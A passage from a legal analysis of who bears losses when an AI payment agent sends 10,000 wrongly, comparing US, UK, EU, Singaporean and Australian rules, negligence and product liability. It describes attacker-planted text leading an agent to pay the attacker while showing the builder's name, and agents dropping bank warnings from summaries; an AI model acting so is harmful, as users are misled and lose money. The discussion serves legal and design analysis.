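The householder may not need to argue about carelessness if her bank has to refund the 10,000. Legislatures have replaced much of the older law for bank transfers. In some countries a customer gets her money back even if she was careless, and in others she bears the whole loss however careful she was.

Most of these laws depend on whether the payment was authorised. A payment is authorised if the customer consented to it, even if somebody lied to obtain her consent, and unauthorised if she did not, as when a thief logs in with her password. When a fraudster deceives a customer into sending money, banks call it authorised push payment fraud. Banks have long refunded most unauthorised payments, but until recently victims of authorised push payment fraud usually bore the loss.

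Version B is an authorised payment because the householder paid the intended amount to the person she meant to pay. Version A is harder to classify. Her click looks like consent, but the bank paid an attacker when she had agreed to pay her builder.

### American consumers: losing a password or sending the money

In the United States, Regulation E covers most electronic transfers from consumer accounts, including debit card payments and app payments between individuals. It generally does not cover wire transfers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* explain the regulation to banks. Under the regulation, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.

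The regulation, as published on the CFPB website, makes an exception when a consumer gives someone else an "access device", which it defines as a card, code or other means of access to her account. That person's transfers do not count as unauthorised unless she has already told the bank that they are no longer allowed.

The exception does not apply if a fraudster tricked the consumer into handing over the device. In one of the Bureau's examples, a caller pretends to be from the consumer's bank, gets her to read out her login details or a confirmation code, and uses them to take her money. That transfer is unauthorised, and the bank cannot argue that she "furnished" the code. But if the caller persuades her to type in his account number and send the money herself, the transfer does not count as unauthorised, because she initiated it.

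The two victims believed the same lie and lost the same amount, but only the one who gave away her security code has a right to a refund. This difference makes more sense as a rule about bank security than as a judgment of fault, since giving a stranger a security code is at least as careless as paying him. A bank can try to detect an intruder, but a customer who sends her own money passes every identity check.

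The guidance still appears to be in place. The Bureau withdrew nearly 70 guidance documents in May 2025, but the law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, updated in April 2026, does not list the FAQs among them. The FAQs were still on the Bureau's website in August 2026. They are a compliance aid, not a regulation, so a court could disagree with them. The Bureau has also become less active in enforcing the law. In March 2025 it dropped a case against three large banks and the operator of Zelle, a payment network that many American banks share.

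### How much of an unauthorised payment she bears

A consumer's share of an unauthorised loss depends on how quickly she reports it. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, sets out three limits for a lost or stolen access device:

- She bears at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the loss or theft.
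- She bears at most $500 if she takes longer. That amount consists of up to $50 for the period before the two days ran out, plus any later transfers that a prompt report would have prevented.
- If she does not report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending a statement that shows it, she bears all later transfers that a report would have prevented, without limit.

Suppose a thief takes $10,000 in one transfer before the householder knows anything is wrong. She is liable for $50 even if she waits a week to report it, because the higher limits apply only to later transfers. If the thief takes another $10,000 on the fourth day and she reports both transfers on the fifth, she is liable for $500. If the bank's records show no access device was involved, she is not liable for any transfers up to the sixtieth day.

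Her carelessness does not raise these limits. Under the CFPB's official *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, even a customer who wrote her PIN on her debit card keeps the full protection. The statute also requires the bank to prove that a transfer was authorised. If version A counts as unauthorised, the householder gets back at least $9,950, however little attention she paid to the approval card.

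### An agent that holds the login

Many customers have already given agents their bank usernames and passwords, often against the bank's terms, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. The bank may not notice that an agent is using the account. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that Chris Ward, who runs enterprise payments at the American bank Truist, doubted that Truist's systems would distinguish him from agents he had built.

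Banks can argue that a customer who shares her login has furnished an access device and is responsible for the results. The CFPB's official *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority the consumer gave. The consumer is fully liable until she tells the bank to stop honouring that person's transfers. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI and calls the position between user and bank "largely settled". The banks' trade body, the Consumer Bankers Association, is more cautious. According to its *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), the usual limits may not apply when agents are involved, and consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes.

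The more cautious view is better, because the exception concerns a *person* who received the access device, and the regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation. The bank would therefore have to argue that the householder gave her login to the vendor. That is plausible if the vendor stores the login on its servers, but less so if the agent runs on her laptop and the vendor never receives it. The bank could argue instead that the agent is only her tool, so she initiated the transfer herself. In version C, where the agent makes its own mistake without an attacker, one of these arguments will probably succeed.

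In version A she can point to somebody else, the attacker, and two of the Bureau's examples support her. In one, a consumer shares her account details with a merchant or lender, and a fraudster steals them by hacking that company. In the other, a fraudster hacks into a consumer's phone and uses the payment app. Both transfers are unauthorised, even though the consumer had willingly shared her details or set up the app. She can argue that the attacker used her agent the way the second fraudster used the phone.

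The bank can reply that the attacker never controlled her account and only planted text that her agent read and acted on. If a fraudster persuaded her brother to send money from an account he was allowed to use, her brother would have initiated the transfer, and she would bear the loss. But this comparison treats the agent as a person who can be deceived. American law on electronic contracts treats software as a tool, and a bank that relies on that view to attribute payments to her can hardly treat the agent as a deceived person when an attacker misuses it.

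The householder's click is a bigger problem. A customer who types in an account number from a fraudster's email has initiated the payment, even though she thought the number was her builder's. The bank will say the householder did much the same when she clicked. She can answer that the other customer saw and entered the number, whereas she herself saw only her builder's name and never gave anyone authority to pay an attacker. This argument is good enough to take to court, particularly since the bank has the burden of proof, but she could easily lose. In October 2025, Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* noted that courts had yet to apply agency law to autonomous AI systems. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect such disputes to test the limits of consumer protection law.

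She would have a better claim if the bank itself supplied the agent. Regulation E also requires banks to correct "incorrect" transfers, a separate category from unauthorised ones. If the bank's own software showed her the builder's name and then paid the scaffolding firm, the bank did not carry out the payment she approved. This argument works in both version A and version C because it does not require a fraudster.

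The bank must reasonably investigate any error she reports, whatever the cause. The Bureau found against an institution that had rejected disputes only because the customers had dealt with the same merchant before. A bank that refused her claim only because her agent had made earlier payments with the same login would be taking a similar shortcut.

Several large banks avoid the problem by not letting outside agents move money. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Wells Fargo has told customers they are responsible for how their agents handle their money. However, no agreement can raise a consumer's liability for an unauthorised transfer above the legal limits.

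### The payment method can decide the result

The householder's rights also depend on how the agent pays. Credit cards come under a different American regulation, Regulation Z, which treats a payment as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. But a cardholder can dispute a charge for goods or services that she did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed.

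That helps her in version B. If she paid the last instalment by credit card, she could dispute the charge because the roof is unfinished. Goodwin expects the merchant, here the builder, to bear the loss in practice. If she paid by bank transfer, she would have to pursue him herself. In Britain too, Coyle points out, card issuers commonly suspend or reverse a disputed credit card charge while they investigate, whereas a customer who paid by transfer has already parted with the money.

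An agent that chooses the payment method may therefore determine the householder's legal protection without telling her. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower costs may use new payment systems, including cryptocurrency-based ones, that lack card networks' protections. "Pay 10,000 to your builder" could accurately describe a card payment, a bank transfer or a cryptocurrency payment, and the householder has no reason to think the difference matters until something goes wrong.

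At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers, rather than customers or banks, should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Neither Regulation E nor Regulation Z assigns these losses to AI providers.

### American firms: following the security procedure

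The bookkeeper's firm has none of these consumer protections. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs the firm's electronic payments, as well as consumers' wire transfers.

Under section 4A-202, an order is authorised if the customer authorised it or is bound by it under the law of agency. Even an unauthorised order can bind the customer if the customer and the bank had agreed on a security procedure for checking orders. The procedure must be commercially reasonable, and the bank must prove that it followed the procedure, acted in good faith and respected any written limits the customer had set. Whether a procedure is commercially reasonable depends on factors such as the customer's usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered and the procedures that similar banks and customers use.

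In *Patco Construction v People's United Bank* (2012), thieves with stolen login details took about $589,000 from a construction company's account over several days. The bank's software had marked the payments as high-risk, but nobody at the bank reviewed them or warned the company. The bank also asked security questions on nearly every payment, which gave the thieves' spyware more chances to record the answers. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the bank's security procedure was not commercially reasonable.

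In *Choice Escrow v BancorpSouth* (2014), the Eighth Circuit held that a bank customer bore the loss after thieves wired $440,000 from its account to Cyprus. The customer had declined the bank's offer of "dual control", under which one employee enters a payment and another approves it.

If a bookkeeper approves an agent's payments after seeing only what the agent wrote, the firm gets much less protection than it would from dual control, because a false payee passes both steps. A bank could offer a better procedure by showing the bookkeeper the payee and account details on the bank's own screen. A firm that declined that procedure to save time would be in the same position as Choice Escrow.

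Even if the bank followed a reasonable procedure, the firm can still avoid the loss under Section 4A-203 by proving two things about whoever caused the order. The first is that the person was not someone the firm had trusted with payments or the security procedure. The second is that the person did not get in through the firm's own systems or use information from a source the firm controlled. In version A the attacker reached the bank through the firm's agent and inbox, so the firm will probably fail to prove the second. Whether the firm was at fault does not matter, just as the householder's carelessness does not affect her right to a refund under Regulation E.

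A bank may not need section 4A-202's rule on security procedures to hold the firm liable. If the bookkeeper's click, together with the access the firm gave its agent, authorised the order, the firm has to pay regardless of which procedure the bank used.

### When the name and the account number do not match

The payment order in version A might contain the builder's name and the attacker's account number. In *Studco Building Systems v 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (2025), the Fourth Circuit decided whether the bank that receives such a payment has to notice the mismatch.

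Studco, a maker of metal building products, regularly bought steel from Olympic Steel. In 2018 fraudsters got into Studco's email and sent it new payment details that appeared to come from Olympic Steel. Studco made four payments totaling more than $550,000 and named Olympic Steel as the recipient, but the account number belonged to an individual customer of a credit union. The money was soon gone. The credit union's software had produced alerts that the name and number did not match, but nobody acted on them.

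The trial judge ordered the credit union to pay. The Fourth Circuit reversed because section 4A-207 lets a receiving bank rely on the account number alone, unless it actually knows that the name and number refer to different people. The bank has no duty to check whether they match. An alert that no employee had read did not give the credit union that knowledge.

The section gives the sender some protection against its own bank. If the recipient was not entitled to the money, the sender does not have to pay for the order unless its bank proves it had warned the sender that payments might be made based on the number alone. Banks can meet this requirement with a sentence in the account agreement, so few firms will benefit. The sender can also claim the money back from the recipient, if the recipient can be found and still has it.

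The bookkeeper's firm would therefore probably bear the whole 10,000 in version A. If the approval card and the payment order both named the builder, her screen and the records of her bank and the receiving bank would all show the right payee, but the money would still go to the attacker.

### Britain: why a bank must obey a deceived customer

In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), the UK Supreme Court considered whether a bank should refuse a payment that its customer has been tricked into making. In 2018 a fraudster convinced Fiona Philipp and her husband that he was working with the authorities and that their savings were in danger. She had Barclays send £700,000 in two payments to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. She argued that the bank should have recognised the signs of fraud and held back the money.

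The court unanimously rejected that claim. Lord Leggatt held that a bank's basic duty is to carry out its customer's instructions promptly, and that it is not the bank's business whether a payment is wise. Mrs Philipp had given clear instructions herself. He thought that Parliament and regulators, not judges, should decide whether banks ought to compensate fraud victims. The court allowed her to continue a separate claim that Barclays had been too slow in trying to recover the money.

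Mrs Philipp had relied on earlier cases, named after *Barclays Bank v Quincecare*, under which a bank should not carry out an order if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Lord Leggatt explained that those cases concern instructions from somebody acting for the customer, such as a director stealing from a company. The director has no real authority to steal, so a bank with good reason for suspicion must check whether the company really wants the payment. If the customer gives the order personally, there is no representative whose authority the bank needs to check.

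This distinction could help a householder whose agent sends the instruction. Mrs Philipp wanted the money to go to the accounts she named, whereas the householder wanted to pay her builder and her agent asked the bank to pay someone else. If the bank could see that an agent was involved and that something was wrong, such as a large payment to a new account under an old payee's name, it would have reason to ask her what she wanted. However, an AI agent is not a legal agent, and the bank will say that her click made the order hers. If there was no warning sign, the bank also had no reason to question the payment.

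### Consent under the British payment rules

The Payment Services Regulations 2017 give British customers a separate right to a refund of unauthorised payments. As Coyle explains, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented in the form she agreed with her bank, usually by entering a PIN or fingerprint. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment unless it can prove that the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, which means taking far less care than expected.

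The householder's claim may be weaker if the agent had unrestricted access to her account. Coyle cites a decision of the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, to show that unlimited access to a card and PIN can make the resulting payments authorised. But the ombudsman often sides with customers if the pattern of payments suggests fraud rather than real consent.

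The rules also require "strong customer authentication" for many online payments, which means checking two independent things, such as a password and the customer's phone. For a remote payment, the bank must normally show the customer the amount and the payee, and tie the authentication to both. If the householder completes this step on her bank's own screen, the agent cannot change what she sees, but the payee's name does little to protect her if the bank just repeats what the agent supplied. If the bank should have authenticated her this way and did not, it generally has to refund her.

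If the agent simply supplies the wrong account number, as in version C, the bank must make reasonable efforts to recover the money, but it does not have to refund a payment that it sent to the number it received.

### Britain's mandatory refunds

Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to refund most consumers whom fraudsters deceive into making a payment. The Payment Systems Regulator created the scheme under a 2023 Act. It covers transfers between British accounts through Faster Payments, which handles most everyday transfers, and CHAPS, which handles large ones. It also protects charities and very small businesses, so the bookkeeper's firm would qualify if it had fewer than ten employees and a low enough turnover. The scheme does not cover international payments like Mrs Philipp's.

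The sending bank refunds the customer up to £85,000 per claim, and the receiving bank then pays half of the refund (Freshfields, 2026). The sending bank can deduct an excess of up to £100, unless the customer is vulnerable. If it deducted the full £100 from a loss of £10,000, the householder would receive £9,900 and each bank would bear £4,950.

The bank can refuse to pay if it proves the customer was grossly negligent in one of four ways: ignoring a specific warning from the bank or the police, failing to report the fraud promptly, refusing reasonable requests for information, or refusing to let the bank inform the police. Failing to read an approval card carefully is not one of these grounds. Even when one applies, the bank must pay a customer whose vulnerability made it harder for her to protect herself.

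British banks compare the payee's name with the name on the receiving account and warn the payer if they differ. If an agent enters the details, the warning may go to the agent, which may dismiss it or leave it out of its summary. The bank would then say that the payer ignored a specific warning, even though she never saw it. It would be hard to call that gross negligence on her part, but the bank could fairly ask why it should pay when her agent didn't pass on the warning.

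In the scheme's first nine months, to June 2025, banks returned about £112 million, or 88% of the money victims lost in cases it covered. The fraud has continued under the scheme. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, counted £450.7 million of authorised push payment losses in 2024 and £257.5 million in the first half of 2025, 12% more than in the first half of 2024. These totals include losses outside the scheme, so they are not directly comparable with the reimbursement figures.

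### When only the agent was deceived

The scheme's definition requires that a fraudster deceived, manipulated or persuaded a *consumer* into transferring money. It also requires that the money went to someone she did not intend to pay, or was for a purpose she did not intend. Version A appears to meet both requirements, because the householder believed the attacker's lie when her agent passed it on, and the money went to someone she did not intend to pay.

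Suppose instead that she had clicked "always allow" a month earlier. The agent reads the attacker's text and sends the 10,000 while she is asleep. The attacker told her nothing, so she was not deceived. The bank could argue that she authorised the payment by giving the agent standing permission, and that the refund scheme does not apply because no consumer was deceived. Coyle warns that such losses may fall into a "liability gap".

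In Britain, the householder therefore has an easier case for a refund if she carelessly approves a payment than if the agent never asks her. If she approves it after reading a false approval card, she is a victim of authorised push payment fraud and will probably get a refund. Without her approval, she has to show that her standing permission did not cover the payment. She may be able to, because someone who lets an agent pay her usual bills has not obviously agreed to payments to strangers.

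The regulator might be able to close the gap without a new Act, because the 2023 statute refers more broadly to payments made after "fraud or dishonesty" and does not require that the customer be the one deceived. Even a wider scheme would not cover an agent's own error, as in version C, because there is no fraud. Banks would resist an extension. Freshfields warns that their total exposure could be significant because agents can authorise payments so quickly, and suggests that they negotiate contracts to share the risk with agent developers.

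British authorities have acknowledged the problem. In March 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority named agentic payments as a policy question in a formal priorities report for the first time, according to Payment Expert (2026). The same article says the explicit consent requirement was designed for humans making deliberate decisions. The Treasury then asked in a consultation whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability still suit AI agents (Lewis Silkin, 2026). The consultation closed on 6 October. A&O Shearman (2026) expects the core consumer protections to stay in legislation while many technical requirements move into the regulator's rules.

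### The European Union: impersonated banks and altered payments

EU customers are entitled to a refund of unauthorised payments, subject to a small contribution and an exception for gross negligence. They have no general right to a refund if they made the payment themselves. In November 2025 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a provisional agreement on a new Payment Services Regulation. Its rules apply only after a transition period, so the older directive still governs payments at the end of 2026.

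The new right to a refund of authorised payments is much narrower than Britain's. It covers a customer deceived by a fraudster pretending to be her bank, provided that she reports the fraud to the police and the bank. It does not cover her if the fraudster pretends to be her builder. Banks will also be liable if they don't have proper fraud prevention in place, and online platforms may have to reimburse banks if they knew about fraudulent content and did not remove it.

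Under another part of the agreement, which could matter more for AI agents, a payment that a fraudster initiates or alters counts as unauthorised, and the bank must refund it in full. In version A, the householder can argue that she approved a payment to her builder and the attacker altered it. The bank can reply that nobody altered it, because the only payment instruction ever created contained the attacker's account number. She has the better argument if the agent had prepared a correct payment before it read the attacker's text. If the number was wrong from the start, the agreement's wording favours the bank, even though the attacker achieved the same thing.

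Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number and warn the payer of any mismatch before she authorises the transfer. A bank that fails to do so and sends the money to the wrong person has to refund it. In version A, the householder could therefore get a refund without any argument about who initiated the payment. In *Studco*, the receiving bank faced no consequences for a similar mismatch because none of its employees knew of it.

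### Singapore and Australia: liability for breaking specific duties

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, makes a bank or telephone company pay for a customer's loss if it neglected specific duties. Banks must impose a 12-hour cooling-off period after a customer activates a new security token, send alerts about outgoing payments, and provide a way to freeze an account at any hour. Telephone companies must filter out fraudulent text messages. If the bank failed in its duties, it bears the whole loss. If only the telephone company failed, it bears the loss, and if both complied, the customer bears it.

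The framework covers only phishing, in which a fraudster impersonates a legitimate organisation, gets the victim to enter her login details on a fake website, and makes a payment she did not authorise. It excludes payments the victim authorised, and therefore most scams. Singapore's police found that victims had sent the money themselves in more than four-fifths of the cases reported in 2024. Version A falls outside the framework even if a court calls the payment unauthorised, because the householder never entered her details on a fake website. She would have to rely on Singapore's general rules on unauthorised payments.

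Since July 2025, police in Singapore have been able to order banks to restrict a person's account if the police reasonably believe she is about to send money to a scammer, even if she insists on paying. If Britain had had such a power in 2018, it might have protected Mrs Philipp's savings. It would not help a householder who has no idea that a fraud is under way.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, passed in February 2025, also makes liability depend on duties, but it does not exclude authorised payments. Businesses in sectors that the government designates must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, disrupt and report scams. The government chose banks, telephone companies and certain digital platforms as the first sectors. A business that breaches its duties can be fined more than A$50 million, and a victim can seek compensation through a complaints body or the courts. Several businesses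 may have to share the loss, but victims are not automatically entitled to a refund.

Under the Australian Act, a scam is an attempt to deceive a consumer, so a false approval card should qualify more easily than a payment an agent made under a standing permission. In version A, the householder would have to show what her bank should reasonably have done, such as delaying a large payment to a new account. An AI vendor has no duties under the framework unless it belongs to a designated sector, although it may have been the business best able to stop the fraud.

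### Who bears the 10,000

The table assumes that the householder approved a single bank transfer, reported the problem promptly and was not grossly negligent. At the American firm, the bookkeeper approved the transfer. The amounts are in local currency and exclude any later claim against the attacker, the builder or the vendor. The outcome of Version B is less certain in Britain than elsewhere. The refund scheme excludes ordinary disputes with a supplier, but a builder who deliberately lies about finishing a roof has arguably done more than deliver late or do poor work. Because the builder has done honest work for the householder for years, a bank will probably treat her complaint as an ordinary dispute.

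| Regime | Version A: an attacker receives the money | Version B: the builder lied about the roof |
|---|---|---|
| United States, consumer | Disputed: the bank bears at least 9,950 if the attacker initiated the transfer; otherwise the householder bears 10,000 | Householder |
| United States, firm | The firm, unless the order was unauthorised and the bank's security procedure was inadequate or the bank did not follow it | The firm |
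| United Kingdom | The two banks bear 4,950 each and the householder 100 | Probably the householder; the banks if the lie counts as fraud under the scheme |
| European Union, present rules | The bank if it failed to check the payee's name; otherwise disputed | Householder |
| European Union, agreed regulation | The bank if the attacker initiated or altered the payment, or if it neglected its duties; otherwise the householder | Householder |
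| Singapore | Outside the framework; the householder, unless the general rules on unauthorised payments help her | Householder |
| Australia | The householder, unless a regulated business broke its duties | Probably the householder |

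## The vendor's liability and how a loss is divided

The householder can try to recover from the vendor whatever her bank does not refund. In Britain that may be only the £100 excess in version A, but an American firm, or a British user who clicked "always allow", may be claiming the whole 10,000. Unlike the attacker, the vendor is easy to find and can probably pay at least part of a claim.

To win in negligence, she has to prove a duty of care, carelessness, causation, and a kind of loss that the law compensates. The last is often the hardest to prove because she lost only money.

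### What a careful vendor would have done

The householder is a customer, and the vendor knows that customers rely on the card when they decide whether to pay. That relationship is a good basis for a duty of care, as it was for the airline passenger in *Moffatt*.

She could also claim that the agent was a defectively designed product. American product liability law developed around physical goods, but the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz thinks it may cover some claims about agents. The firm expects courts to ask whether a safer design was feasible and whether the developer adequately considered the risks of letting the agent act on its own. A court would ask similar questions in a negligence case.

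In version C her complaint is simple, because the card named the builder but the instruction was to pay the scaffolding firm. In a safer design, ordinary code would copy the payee's details from the instruction onto the card, so the language model couldn't write them. The vendor would struggle to argue that this is impractical, because AP2 already requires consent screens with no language model in them.

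Copying would not have been enough in version A if the instruction paired the builder's name with the attacker's account number. The householder would have seen a familiar name and a number she did not recognize. A warning such as "You have never paid this account before" might have stopped her. She has to identify a precaution that would have prevented her loss and show that a reasonable vendor would have taken it.

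She can also argue that the vendor left the agent open to manipulation. Prompt injection is a known risk, but the vendor can reply that nobody knows how to prevent every attack, so one successful attack does not prove carelessness. Her better argument is that a vendor that knows of a weakness it cannot fix should limit the damage, for instance by capping payments to new accounts or holding them for a day.

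A claim that the vendor failed to warn her is weaker. She would have to show that a warning would have changed what she did, and a general warning at sign-up about security risks probably would not have. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of such problems were more likely to approve actions without close review. A warning about this particular account would have been much more useful, but a complaint that it was missing is really about the design of the card.

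The company that sells the agent may have built it on another company's model. Anat Lior told Axios that leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but companies that host or deploy models may deserve a share of it when their choices contribute to the harm. The seller designed the approval step in these examples, so the householder has a more direct claim against the seller than against the laboratory.

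### The click and the crime

The vendor may admit that it was careless and still argue that somebody else's later act caused the loss. It can point to the householder's click and, in version A, to the attacker's crime.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, illustrate the problem with a train accident. The engineer neglects to sound the horn, and an inattentive driver drives onto the crossing and dies. Under an older approach, judges looked for the final cause of an accident, so the driver's own carelessness defeated any claim against the railway. Under the modern approach, a jury can find both at fault and assign each a percentage.

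The householder's click came after the vendor's carelessness, as the driver's mistake came after the engineer's. Her click excuses the vendor even less than the driver's mistake excuses the engineer, because the vendor designed the system to rely on her click and supplied the words that led her to make it. If she was careless, a court can reduce her damages without rejecting her claim.

The American rules on whether the attacker's crime excuses the vendor are in the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably permits someone else's misconduct. Under section 34, a careless party is liable only for harm that results from the risks that made its conduct careless. Suppose a badly made car stalls on railway tracks, and a train engineer who has time to stop deliberately hits it. The carmaker is not liable,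 because a deliberate collision is not a foreseeable risk of a car that stalls. But prompt injection is the risk that makes it careless to leave an agent unguarded, so under section 34 the attacker's crime does not excuse the vendor.

Goldberg and Zipursky deny that section 34 describes the law as courts apply it. They say that courts treat helping someone else to do wrong differently from causing harm directly, and impose liability for such help only on limited grounds. A federal appeals court dismissed a property owner's claim against a fertilizer manufacturer over buildings damaged by a terrorist bomb. An Illinois court refused to hold a man liable for co-signing a car loan, even if he knew that the driver tended to be careless. The usual starting point is that nobody has a duty to stop a third person from harming someone else.

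This is a serious objection, but the householder's case differs from those. The fertilizer manufacturer had no dealings with the owner of the buildings, whereas the vendor sold the householder a service, and its product gave her false information and then sent the instruction. She is complaining about what the vendor's software did as well as what it let a criminal do. A court would still have to extend section 34, which covers only physical harm.

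### A doctor between the manufacturer and the patient

A vendor might also borrow the learned intermediary doctrine from American drug cases. Under that doctrine, a prescription drug manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor about the risks instead of the patient. The doctor knows the patient, weighs the risks and decides whether to prescribe. If the manufacturer warned the doctor properly and the doctor ignored the warning, the patient's claim is against the doctor.

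The learned intermediary doctrine protects a drug manufacturer only if it gave the doctor adequate information. A manufacturer that tells doctors a dangerous drug is safe cannot blame them for prescribing it. The vendor could make a similar defence by arguing that it left the decision to the householder, but the card she was shown misdescribed the payment.

The doctrine also assumes the intermediary exercises real judgment. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a nurse at a public clinic gave a baby an oral polio vaccine, and the baby developed polio. No doctor had considered whether this child should have the vaccine, so the court held that the manufacturer should have made sure the warning reached her parents. A person who approves dozens of routine requests a day may resemble the nurse more than a prescribing doctor.

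The comparison fits the small firm better than the householder. The bookkeeper stands between the vendor and the firm that loses the money, whereas the householder both makes the decision and bears the loss. If the agent had accurately told the bookkeeper that the account was new and unverified, the vendor could fairly say that the decision was the firm's.

### When the only loss is money

Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not result from personal injury or property damage. Courts in England and the United States often refuse to award damages for it in negligence claims, even when the defendant was plainly careless.

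In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors digging up a road cut the power cable to a steel factory. The metal in the furnace lost £368 in value, and the factory lost £400 in profit on it. The factory also lost £1,767 in profit on four more batches that it could not melt while the power was off. The English Court of Appeal awarded the £368 and the £400 but not the £1,767, because that loss did not result from damage to the factory's property.

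The householder's lost 10,000 is like the four missing batches, because her bank balance is a debt the bank owes her and nobody damaged anything she owned. If the agent had controlled her heating and burst a pipe, she could have claimed for a ruined floor worth 10,000, but when it sends the same sum to a thief, a claim based only on defective software may well fail.

Courts have two main reasons for the rule. The first is fear of what Benjamin Cardozo, an American judge, called "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". For example, a single power cut can cost thousands of businesses money. The second is that people who have a contract can agree between themselves who bears the risk of financial loss. The first reason has little force here, since the vendor's software prepared a payment of a known sum for a known customer. The second is stronger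 because the householder has a contract with the vendor, although the vendor probably wrote all of it and may have capped its own liability.

Negligent misrepresentation is an exception, because someone who takes responsibility for giving another person accurate information can be liable for money that person loses by relying on it. The householder should therefore base her claim on the false statement on the card as well as on the defect in the software that produced it. Deceit also covers purely financial loss.

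This helps her only if she was shown a card. A user who clicked "always allow" a month earlier saw no statement about the payment that went wrong, so she may have to rely on her contract or on the vendor's general statements about the agent. She is also the user most likely to fall outside Britain's refund scheme.

### The new European rules on defective products

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), numbered 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It defines software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or the manufacturer's servers, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

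The new directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave 9 December by mistake (Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe, 2026). An agent already on the market stays under the 1985 directive unless an update or its own continued learning changes it substantially. EU directives take effect through national laws, and by September only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished passing them. Northern Ireland must also implement the new rules, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. Coyle points out that strict product liability in the rest of the United Kingdom remains largely limited to physical goods.

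The Directive's list of compensable damage covers:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally.

Pure economic loss is not on the list, and the preamble states that it does not trigger liability by itself. The householder therefore cannot recover her 10,000 under the Directive. The small firm cannot claim under it at all, because only human beings can.

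Suppose the attacker's text in version A also makes the agent delete her family photographs, and she pays a specialist 800 to recover them. She can claim the 800 from the vendor without proving carelessness. If she had a free backup, she would probably have no loss to claim. She still cannot claim the 10,000, even though the same text, agent and vendor were behind both losses.

For damage it covers, the Directive addresses most of the vendor's likely excuses. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider relevant cybersecurity requirements, and according to the preamble, a security vulnerability can make a product defective. A manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe by listing its dangers. Reasonably foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. Clicking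 through an approval prompt without much thought seems at least as foreseeable. A company that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

Under the preamble, information is not a product, so the rules do not apply to the contents of an e-book or media file. The vendor might argue that a false approval card is also only information. But the householder's photographs disappeared because the software deleted them, and the preamble recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution".

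She would also find it easier to prove her case. If she presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the vendor does not comply. It must also presume a defect, or the link between the defect and the damage, if proving it would be excessively difficult and she shows that it is likely. She would not have to explain how the AI works. Lanphear and colleagues report that the draft laws in Finland and Sweden omit the word "excessive", which may make the presumption easier to get there. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions.

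Under Article 13, a third party's act, such as the attacker's crime, does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect in the product also caused the damage. The preamble gives the example of someone who exploits a security weakness. The victim's own fault can reduce or eliminate the award, for example if she negligently failed to install an update that would have prevented the damage. If the householder was 15% at fault, a court could reduce the 800 to 680, but it could not deduct anything more for the attacker's crime.

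The manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge available did not allow anyone to discover the defect. That defence looks weak for prompt injection because security experts already know about it. A vendor also cannot use a contract to limit or exclude its liability under the Directive.

The European Parliament and Council left other kinds of claim to national law. The householder can still sue over the 10,000 in contract or negligence, but can't rely on the Directive's rules on proof, third-party acts or contract terms. The Directive therefore makes a company strictly liable for deleted photographs but not for a stolen payment, which most people would consider the greater risk of a payment agent.

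### California and the autonomous machine

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, passed as AB 316 and in effect since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule applies to all kinds of harm.

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) found no example of a defendant succeeding with such an argument, and cited Air Canada's failed attempt in *Moffatt*. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text therefore preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

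In version C, the vendor cannot argue in a Californian court that nobody is responsible because its agent confused the two payees on its own. It can still argue that it took reasonable care, that it could not have foreseen the mistake, or that the householder should have checked. In version A, it can still blame the attacker. The section creates no new claim and does not remove the bar on pure economic loss.

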